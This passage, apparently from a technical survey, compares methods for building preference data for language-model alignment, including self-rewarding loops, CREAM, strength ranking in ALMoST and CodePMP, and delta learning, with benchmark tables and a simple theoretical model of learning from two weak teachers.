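A wrong label can do more damage in this loop than with a fixed judge, because training on it changes the model that produces the next labels. If M1 scores answers higher for including facts that are not in the source, M2 will tend to write more such facts and may also score answers that contain them even higher.

*Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, SIGIR 2025) measures errors in self-labelling against human preferences on MT-Bench. It reports an error rate of 79.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the model scores answers one at a time, but most of these errors are ties or unreadable scores rather than wrong preferences. The next table gives the results for all four models tested. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out ties and unreadable scores.

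| Judge | Correct | Wrong answer preferred | Tie | Wrong format | Correct among stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 31.2% | 11.4% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 73% |
| Llama-2-70B-Instruct | 20.0% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 39.3% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 11.6% | 25.5% | 7.2% | 83% |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores in the wrong format account for nearly half of all judgments and about 61% of the errors. The self-rewarding loop can't make pairs from these scores, and it drops ties. It would therefore discard about three quarters of this model's judgments, and roughly one in four of the remaining labels would be wrong. That error rate is still high, but far below the overall 79.8%. The rate in a real loop would also differ, because the loop averages three scores and compares the best of four answers with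 the worst.

The largest of the four models made few format errors but still gave tied scores on a quarter of the pairs. Zhai and colleagues address both problems by showing the model two answers, asking which is better, and comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters A and B, averaged over both orders of the answers. The model no longer has to write a score, and exact ties become very unlikely.

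Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. Self-rewarding with scores, and without seed data for judging, raised this to 28.2%. Using letter probabilities as labels, still with DPO, raised it to 41.7%. Getting usable labels from the model therefore mattered a great deal, even though nothing had improved its underlying judgment.

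### Answers of similar quality

All the answers in a self-rewarding pair come from the same model. As the model improves, even its worst answer to a prompt may be good, and the chosen and rejected answers may differ mainly in wording. The label then carries almost no information about quality, but DPO still treats it as certain. Zhai and colleagues point out that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities grows, so training always favors a wider gap.

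One remedy is to give each label a degree of confidence. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and let $q$ be the confidence that the label is right. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

When $q = 1$, this is ordinary DPO. For any lower $q$, the loss is smallest where $\sigma(m) = q$. At $q = 0.8$, for example, training stops pushing the answers apart once $m$ reaches $\log 4$, about 1.39. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is smallest at $m = 0$, so training does not push them apart.

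Zhai and colleagues set $q$ for each pair from the letter probabilities, after rescaling them because the model was underconfident. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.7% to 43.7% and made the answers about 12% shorter.

In an earlier method with the same form of loss, Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, estimate the confidence from how well two successive models agree. The method works like this:

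1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and its predecessor each rank the five. They don't write scores, which Wang and colleagues found unreliable in models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking uses the implicit reward from DPO, $\log\pi_t(y \mid x) - \log\pi_0(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since the initial model.
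3. The researchers compare the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the number of answer pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.
4. They average $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts and use the result as $q$.

Five answers form ten pairs. If the two models agree on eight and disagree on two, $\tau$ is 0.6 and the prompt contributes 0.8 to the average.

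Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to learn less from doubtful pairs. But the algorithm averages over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same $q$, and a clear preference loses as much weight as a doubtful one. The next table shows mean accuracy on five tests of science questions, social reasoning and school mathematics. Wang and colleagues included an external reward model, which also used the tests' training labels, to show how far ordinary self-rewarding could go with a better judge.

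| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Self-rewarding, one round | 81.0 | 48.0 |
| Self-rewarding, two rounds | 80.7 | 40.1 |
| CREAM, one round | 81.7 | 48.8 |
| CREAM, two rounds | 83.4 | 50.5 |
| External reward model, two rounds | 82.1 | 59.4 |

With Llama-3, two rounds of CREAM beat even the external reward model. Softer labels limit the harm from a bad judge but don't improve its judgment. For the weaker Llama-2, CREAM prevented a nine-point fall but gained only about one point over SFT, while the external reward model gained ten.

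The rankings were very unstable. Under ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3, the models before and after the first round picked the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from two random rankings of five answers. With CREAM, this rose to 19%, and to 59% a round later. The instability could come from answers of similar quality or from a poor judge, and these figures can't distinguish the two. A preference that both models share, such as one for added background, would make the rankings more stable and so raise $q$.

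### Two signals from one model

A developer can use a model trained with DPO to compare answers either by prompting it for a verdict or by calculating its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two methods agree. With Mistral-7B, they disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third, close to the 50% expected by chance.

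The prompted verdicts were also poor. On RewardBench, this model was right about 50% of the time, and a version its developer had already tuned to follow instructions was right about 60% of the time. These figures exclude ties, so they cover the verdicts that would have become training labels. Both are well below the 73% for a related Mistral model in Zhai and colleagues' test, which used different answer pairs.

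Zhou and colleagues added a training penalty for disagreement between the two signals and applied DPO only to pairs on which the signals agreed. They also averaged the verdict over four versions of the judging prompt and subtracted a penalty for length in later rounds. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding with scores ended at 10.7%, almost unchanged, and training with an external reward model reached 15.9%. Repeating the last round without the disagreement penalty gave 22.7%, and repeating it without the agreement filter gave 22.4%.

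In their results for the instruction-tuned Mistral, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds of self-rewarding, while the average answer grew by 85%. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%, so most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

Labels were more accurate when the two signals agreed than when either signal was used alone. But the signals are not independent, because the implicit reward comes from training on the model's earlier verdicts. If those verdicts favoured answers with facts from outside the source document, both signals may score such answers higher, and filtering for agreement would keep the faulty labels.

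### Training the judge as well

The original loop trains the model only on answers and relies on its judging getting better as a side effect. Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 extension by a group that included Yuan, adds a step where the model compares its own judgments and learns from the better ones. According to figures that Zhai and colleagues collected, four rounds of Meta-Rewarding brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding. Both methods first used seed data to teach the model to judge.

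*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, with no seed data, to train a model both to write answers and to judge them. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and judges each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of wins, counting only comparisons between answers of similar length and giving more credit to shorter winners. The shares of wins also determine an overall ranking of the four answers. A judgment earns +1 if it agrees with that ranking and −1 if it doesn't.

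With Qwen3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for judgments, it rose only to 54.5%, so most of the gain came from training the judge. In the same comparison, self-rewarding scored 51.3% and Meta-Rewarding 54.7%, but Ou and colleagues ran both without the seed data that the original methods used, which probably lowered both scores.

The reward for judgments measures consistency, so it can reinforce a mistake the model makes often. Suppose the model usually prefers the answer with the sentence about Saturn, so that this answer ranks first overall. An occasional judgment in favour of the plain answer would then earn −1, even if the model had recognized that the notice doesn't mention Saturn's size, and training would make such judgments rarer.

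Ou and colleagues also tested summaries of news articles. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the original Qwen3-8B's 62.8% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The researchers did not check the summaries' claims against the articles, so the preference could reflect better writing, fuller coverage or greater faithfulness.

### Fully self-generated data

Yin, Wei and colleagues had the model write the prompts too, in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (October 2025). They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model already tuned for chat, short descriptions of people from a public collection and asked it to write a question each person might ask. The model then wrote two answers to each question and chose between them. Apart from the descriptions, all the training data came from the model.

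The researchers trained on the pairs with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. Training on 60,000 pairs raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 51.1% to 69.2%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

They also compared sources of labels, this time with 10,000 prompts and Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge on AlpacaEval:

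| Source of labels | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma itself | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| Random choice | 8.8% | not reported |

Gemma's own labels led to better results than GPT-4o's on both measures. GPT-4o-mini's labels did slightly better than Gemma's once the comparison allowed for length. Yin and colleagues conclude that Gemma is a surprisingly strong judge of its own answers, but these win rates may not measure how accurate the labels are. GPT-4o's labels did much worse than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Yet when the researchers rated the chosen answers for correctness, completeness, clarity, usefulness and relevance, the averages were almost identical, at 9.58 out of 10 for Gemma's choices, 9.55 for GPT-4o-mini's and 9.52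 for GPT-4o's. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points in win rate.

The training method mattered as much as the labels. On the same self-labelled pairs, the win rate was 74.0% with SimPO and 49.8% with DPO. Random labels made the model much worse than it was before training, which suggests that SimPO with these settings could do serious damage when the labels were poor.

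AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers one answer to another. It can't show how many of Gemma's labels were right, because it tests the trained model and has no correct labels for the training pairs. It also doesn't check answers against a source document. If Gemma and Qwen2-72B-Instruct both rate answers with extra background higher, Gemma's labels would train it to add more background. Its win rate would then rise even as its answers to questions about a supplied text became less faithful.

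## Ranking answers by the size and prompt of the model that wrote them: ALMoST

Unlike the Tülu 3 recipe and self-rewarding, strength ranking doesn't require a model to read the answers. Kim and colleagues published an early version in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* in May 2023, eight months before *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They wanted preference data that didn't require many human labels or a proprietary model such as ChatGPT. They called the resulting model ALMoST, for Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset.

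ALMoST used LLaMA models from Meta that had not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, so it needs a few example conversations in its prompt to behave like an assistant. The rule of thumb was that a larger model with more and better examples writes the better answer.

### One prompt from ranking to final model

Kim and colleagues ranked five combinations of model and prompt. Most of the prompts used "HHH" examples, which the AI company Anthropic had written to show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The best-ranked combination used examples that Kim and colleagues called "Faithful". The next table shows the ranking with invented answers to the question about the observatory's opening days and tour.

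| Rank | Model and examples | Invented answer | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30B, three Faithful | It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn. Saturn is the second-largest planet in the Solar System. | 124 |
| 2 | 30B, five HHH | It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | 67 |
| 3 | 13B, three HHH | The tour covers Saturn. | 23 |
| 4 | 7B, three HHH | It opens every evening in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | 62 |
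| 5 | 7B, one HHH | I don't know. | 13 |

In any pair from this list, the higher-ranked answer is labeled as chosen. This rule will sometimes be wrong because a large model can write a bad answer, so two filters remove suspicious pairs.

The first filter uses keywords and length. It discards answers with phrases such as "I don't know", which removes the fifth answer. It also requires the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected answer or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ is the mean length of the five answers and $S$ is their standard deviation. Here $M$ is about 58 and $S$ about 39, so the threshold is about 38 characters. The third answer is below the threshold and shorter than the fourth, so the filter drops the pair that prefers the third to the fourth. The other five pairs pass.

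Kim and colleagues included the length test because very short answers were often failed generations. They allowed some shorter answers to win so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer longer answers. In the observatory example, though, the dropped pair was useful because it ranked an incomplete answer above one that contradicts the notice. The keyword test is also a poor fit for grounded generation, because it removes refusals even when the source doesn't contain the answer.

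The second filter is a reward model that Kim and colleagues trained on data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. ALMoST keeps a pair only if this model also scores the chosen answer higher. The labels that remain therefore depend on the text of the answers as well as on rank. If the second answer is better than the first, the filter can discard the pair but can't reverse its label.

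After filtering, 13,687 pairs remained, and Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on them. A prompted LLaMA model then wrote several answers to each new prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest became examples for SFT. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the resulting model to write answers with high scores.

Human evaluators preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55.0% of the time and to Dolly-v2 58.5% of the time. Stanford's Alpaca was trained on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, and Dolly-v2 on answers written by people. ALMoST used neither kind of answer, so this was a good result for 2023, though it doesn't measure how accurate the labels were.

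### Size and prompt quality

Kim and colleagues also tested the rule of thumb. They compared each combination of model size, number of examples and prompt type with Alpaca-7B 160 times. With the same type of prompt, larger models won more often, as the rule assumes. But the 7B model with the Faithful examples had a higher win rate than the 30B model with the HHH examples, so the choice of prompt could matter more than a fourfold difference in size.

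This doesn't contradict ALMoST's ranking, because only the largest model received the Faithful examples. The ranking therefore never placed an answer from a large model with an ordinary prompt above one from a small model with a better prompt. It does limit how far others can apply the rule, because ranking answers by size alone when the prompts also vary could get many labels backwards.

The "Faithful" prompt asked for fuller, longer and better-formatted answers. It contained no source document, so its name has little to do with faithfulness as defined for grounded generation. Because answers from this prompt ranked first, the labels favored fullness, which can conflict with keeping to a source.

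### GPT-4 over ChatGPT over InstructGPT

Later in 2023, Xu, Rosset and colleagues applied the same idea to three OpenAI models, without the filters, in *Contrastive Post-training Large Language Models on Data Curriculum*. They call one model superior to another if people would on average prefer its answers. They ranked the models using results from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 had chosen its own answers over InstructGPT's 95.3% of the time and over ChatGPT's 83.5%. ChatGPT had beaten InstructGPT 89.4% of the time.

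These figures also give a rough error rate for the labels. If the training prompts were like AlpacaEval's and GPT-4 were a perfect judge, the rule would mislabel about one in 20 pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT answers, and about one in six pairs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT answers. The true rates could be higher, because GPT-4 was judging its own answers.

The training data came from Alpaca's 52,000 prompts, each answered by all three models. Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with DPO on each kind of pair and compared the results with a LLaMA-7B trained with SFT on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 judged the comparisons on AlpacaEval and on a second set of 218 prompts from the WizardLM project.

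| Training of LLaMA-7B | AlpacaEval win rate | WizardLM win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 48.6% | 58.8% |
| DPO, GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 56.0% | 68.1% |
| DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | 61.2% | 72.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the pair with the widest quality gap works best, perhaps because it has the fewest wrong labels. But most of the improvement seems to come from GPT-4's answers. With InstructGPT's answers as the rejected ones, replacing ChatGPT's chosen answers with GPT-4's added 11 points on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4's answers as the chosen ones, widening the gap by rejecting InstructGPT's instead of ChatGPT's added 3.6 points there and none on WizardLM. Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no rejected answers at all, beat all three DPO runs. (Later work on delta learning separates the two effects by using chosen answers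 from weak models.)

The evidence for training on pairs is stronger when DPO follows SFT. After three passes of SFT on GPT-4's answers, the model's win rates were 72.8% on AlpacaEval and 64.4% on WizardLM. One pass of DPO on pairs that ranked GPT-4's answers above InstructGPT's raised them to 77.3% and 80.6%. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter Microsoft model that had already learned from GPT-4's outputs, also gained more from DPO than from further SFT. On AlpacaEval, it won 55.0% of comparisons with ChatGPT after DPO and 50.4% after more SFT.

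One sample answer shows that these win rates can miss factual errors. Asked how US states got their names, Orca gave a longer and more polished answer after DPO than before. It wrote that "Penn" in Pennsylvania is a Latin word for hill and refers to the Pennines, which it placed in the Appalachian Mountains. The Pennines are in England, and the state is named after the Penn family. DPO improved the style of this answer but not its accuracy. Orca's earlier answer also had doubtful etymologies, so this isn't evidence that DPO made it less accurate.

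### Wide gaps first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of the pairs. They treated GPT-4 over InstructGPT as easy to learn from, because the gap between the models is wide, and ChatGPT over InstructGPT as hard, because the gap is narrower. In one order, the probability of drawing an easy pair fell steadily from 1 to 0 over training. The reverse order started with hard pairs.

All three runs in the next table started from the SFT model trained on ChatGPT's answers and used the same number of pairs. The columns give their win rates against that model and against an SFT model trained on GPT-4's answers.

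| Order of pairs | AlpacaEval, against ChatGPT SFT | WizardLM, against ChatGPT SFT | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 SFT | WizardLM, against GPT-4 SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 70.4% | 66.2% | 58.7% | 51.9% |
| Easy, then hard | 72.5% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Hard, then easy | 68.8% | 74.1% | 56.8% | 47.4% |

Going from easy to hard pairs beat using easy pairs alone on all four measures, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. The reverse order was worst on three measures and best on the fourth, which suggests a fair amount of noise. With only 218 WizardLM prompts, a five-point difference is about 11 prompts.

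### No comparison with a judge's labels

None of these experiments compares strength ranking with a judge that reads the same pairs. Xu and colleagues rule out a judge as too expensive, estimating that labeling the five million examples used for Orca with GPT-4 would cost $150,000, or three cents each.

The paper includes a comparison with "RLAIF", short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The term usually means that a model supplies the labels, but here the labels were the same strength rankings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs they had used for DPO, then trained LLaMA to score highly on it. The resulting model wrote unreadable text and won none of its comparisons. For a request to make a fried rice recipe vegan, the reward model scored a string of broken words at 34.6 and a coherent recipe at 22.2. They also tried two existing reward models from Open Assistant.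 The models trained with these wrote coherent answers but won only 36.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the model trained by SFT on ChatGPT's answers.

These results are more informative about reinforcement learning with a poor reward model than about who should label the pairs, but they do suggest a weakness in the pairs themselves. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT, and DPO could exploit those differences too.

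### Two models from one family

A developer can reduce such differences by taking both answers from one model family, a set of models with the same basic design and similar training but different sizes. ALMoST's five combinations all used LLaMA. *CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, and checked whether the larger one was better.

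CodePMP prepares reward models for reasoning tasks by training them on pairs of computer programs. A model writes a description of some code from GitHub. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder then writes the chosen program from that description, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version writes the rejected one. Yu and colleagues produced millions of pairs this way, with no judge or filter to check which program was better.

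Among models of one family compared on several coding abilities, the larger model was better at all of them. Across families the gaps were irregular, with some close to zero and some reversed. If two models are better at different kinds of task, a rule that always prefers one of them mislabels many of the prompts where the other is better, even if the preferred model is stronger overall. Models within a family differ mainly in size, so the same model is more likely to be better at every task.

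Even within a family, the larger model doesn't always write the better program. GPT-4o agreed with 75.12% of CodePMP's labels, compared with 71.56% for CodeUltraFeedback, a coding dataset whose labels cost more to produce. By this measure, choosing the larger model's program worked at least as well, though some of GPT-4o's disagreements could be its own mistakes. Yu and colleagues report no such figure for pairs across families, so how mixing families affects agreement is unknown.

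Models from one family also tend to write alike. CodePMP's chosen programs averaged 194.5 tokens and its rejected ones 189.9, so length was a weak clue to which program was chosen. This similarity may be why pairs from the two DeepSeek models worked better than pairs with the original GitHub code as the chosen answer. With those GitHub pairs, a reward model might distinguish human code from model code by style alone, without learning which program is better.

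CodePMP pretraining helped reward models judge reasoning. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the correct solution in 92.7% of pairs with CodePMP and 87.8% without it. On a general test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 58% to 77% on summaries but fell from 52% to 49% on safety. The summary score doesn't separate faithfulness to the source from other qualities of a good summary.

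The rule would work for grounded generation only if the larger model were more faithful to the source as well as more capable. FaithConflict tests faithfulness separately. CodePMP's evidence covers only programming.

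## Pairing a weak model with a weaker one: delta learning and Olmo 3

In the 2023 experiments with GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT, the chosen answers came from models far stronger than the one being trained, so the gains could have come from the good answers alone. In July 2025, Geng and colleagues tested whether training on pairs still helps when the chosen answers are no better than what the model can already write. They call the quality gap between the two answers the delta, and they call learning from this gap delta learning.

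### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard a developer wants to improve. As in the DPO loss, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The delta learning hypothesis holds that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, for which two conditions are true:

1. The chosen answer is no better than the model's current ability, so SFT on it makes the model worse or at best doesn't help.
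2. Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that every quality gap helps, and some of the gaps that Geng and colleagues tried did harm. It also concerns one standard of quality at a time, and the chosen response in a pair can be more helpful in general but less faithful than the rejected one.

### Three small tests

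In one test, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which contains answers from models of very different strength. They removed all answers from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left Vicuna-33B as the strongest source of answers. They trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions.

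| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the model to copy the chosen answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those same answers over the rejected ones made it slightly better. However, GPT-4 had scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so this test combines weak answers with labels from a strong judge.

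A second test used the number of bold section headings in an answer, a quality that is easy to count. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with fewer headings than that.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
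| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

After training on pairs that preferred three headings to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught it to write more headings, but the pairs set no upper limit. This result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk for grounded generation. If chosen answers contain slightly more outside facts than rejected ones, training could make the model add far more outside facts than any answer in the data contains.

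The last test was of general quality, with answers ranked by the strength of the model that wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its smaller 3-billion-parameter relative answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the larger model's answer was always the chosen one. Geng and colleagues then trained the larger model on these pairs with DPO, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average across eight scores rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2, and with SFT on the model's own answers, it fell to 62.7. The gain is small, and one of the eight scores fell by 1.3 points. The fall with reversed labels is evidence that the gain came from the direction of the labels and not from DPO in general.

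### Tülu 3 without a judge

The main experiment replaces both the strong models and the GPT-4o judge in the Tülu 3 recipe:

1. Geng and colleagues took the Tülu 3 prompts and removed duplicates, which left 264,806.
2. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote the chosen answer to each prompt.
3. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote the rejected answer.
4. DPO on these pairs trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as in the original recipe.

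Producing the answers took about 6% of the computation used for the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o, which rated a sample for comparison only, gave the chosen answers an average of 3.98 out of 5, versus 4.44 for those in the original data.

Even so, the two datasets led to almost the same average over 11 benchmarks. The table also gives five of the individual scores.

| Model | Average of 11 | MATH | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | DROP |
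|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 7.2 | 46.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 31.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 46.8 | 61.2 |
| The same after DPO on Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| The same after DPO on Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 56.1 | 62.5 |

Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only in its average score. It scored twice as high as the starting model on MATH and ten points higher on TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement on those tests could come from chosen answers that were better than the starting model's own. Pairs from two small Llama models are a cleaner test. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the starting model's 76.0, but training the starting model to prefer that Llama's answers to those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised its score to 81.5. Its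 average over all 11 benchmarks rose to 61.1.

The recipe also worked with another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training on the Qwen pairs raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on OLMo 2's own preference data, which its developers had made in much the same way as Tülu 3's, gave 54.8. Replacing DPO with SimPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT gave an average of 62.4.

None of the 11 benchmarks tests faithfulness. DROP comes closest because its questions are about supplied passages, and the Qwen pairs raised the DROP score by less than a point. DROP checks only whether the short answer is right, so a model could do well on it and still add unsupported sentences to a summary. TruthfulQA rose by almost 11 points, but it tests factuality, by checking whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

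Geng and colleagues also read some of the pairs to see how the Qwen models differed. In some, the larger model solved a problem that the smaller one got wrong. In others, the larger model showed its reasoning while the smaller one gave only the result. The larger model also sometimes gave more detail on knowledge questions.

The average lengths don't show this. Chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A few such answers can raise the smaller model's average above the larger model's, even if the larger model usually writes more.

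### How wide the gap must be

To vary the gap, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. The larger model always wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the gap as the difference between the two models' average ratings.

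Wider gaps led to better models up to about 0.55 points, after which the results levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. This helps explain why the weak-model recipe matched it, since both datasets had gaps beyond the point where wider gaps stopped helping.

Two datasets left the model worse than before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and the models with 32 and 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than anything the model being trained can write, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

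The quality of the chosen answers mattered less than the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was far weaker than the starting model, produced smaller gains than the gap alone would predict. But once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's own, better ones added little. The best DPO run with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. That comparison favours DPO somewhat, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained with SFT on strong answers and had less to gain from more of it.

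Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models for general quality, not faithfulness to a source. Its labels agreed with the strength ranking on 80.5% of the pairs. Changing the other fifth of the labels made little difference overall, with an average score of 62.9 after training on GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 after training on the ranking. Scores on individual benchmarks differed more. TruthfulQA was 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.7 with the ranking, while MATH was two points lower with GPT-4o's labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2, which fits judges' known bias toward longer answers.

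### Why two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. The points $x$ come from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. A point's true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a vector of length one and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Each model is also a vector $\theta$ and labels points by the same rule, so its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$:

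$$\mathrm{accuracy}(\theta) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(\theta,\theta^*)\big)$$

Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every point. The label from $\theta_c$ is the chosen one and the label from $\theta_r$ the rejected one, whether or not either is right. A student, $\theta_0$, trains on a simplified preference loss, $-(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x))$, where $p_\theta(1 \mid x) = \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$. For a single point, the resulting update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. It is zero wherever the teachers agree, so the student learns only from points on which they disagree. Averaged over all points, training moves the student in the direction

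$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Write $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines between $\theta^*$ and the two teachers and the student. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, even if both are worse than chance. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction, but errors that only one of them makes do not. The theorem therefore requires

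$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle \theta_0^{\perp}, v^{\perp}\rangle > 0$$

where $\theta_0$ has length one and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal. The second is large when the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's existing error. If $\kappa$ is positive, the dimension is high enough, and training uses suitable steps and stops in time, the student improves with high probability.

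A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the difference between two misleading teachers can be useful. Let the first number measure keeping to the source and the second some other trait, such as length or style, so that the true direction is $(1, 0)$. One teacher is $(-0.1, 0.995)$ and the other is $(-0.4, 0.917)$. Both mislead, with accuracies of about 47% and 37%, but the first minus the second is $(0.3, 0.08)$, which is close to the true direction.

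If the weaker teacher is instead $(-0.4, -0.917)$, its accuracy and the quality gap stay the same. But the difference becomes $(0.3, 1.91)$, which is mostly in the other trait.

The next table follows a student as training moves it from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more training.

| Difference between teachers | Student at the start | Accuracy at $\lambda=0$ | At $\lambda=0.3$ | At $\lambda=1$ |
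|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.08) | (0.8, 0.6) | 79.5% | 80.5% | 82.4% |
| (0.3, 1.91) | (0.8, 0.6) | 79.5% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| (0.3, 1.91) | (0.8, −0.6) | 79.5% | 99.1% | 72.2% |

In the middle row, the student already has too much of the other trait, and training gives it more. In the last row, it starts with too little, so the same teachers help at first, but longer training gives it too much. This is why the theorem limits the length of training.

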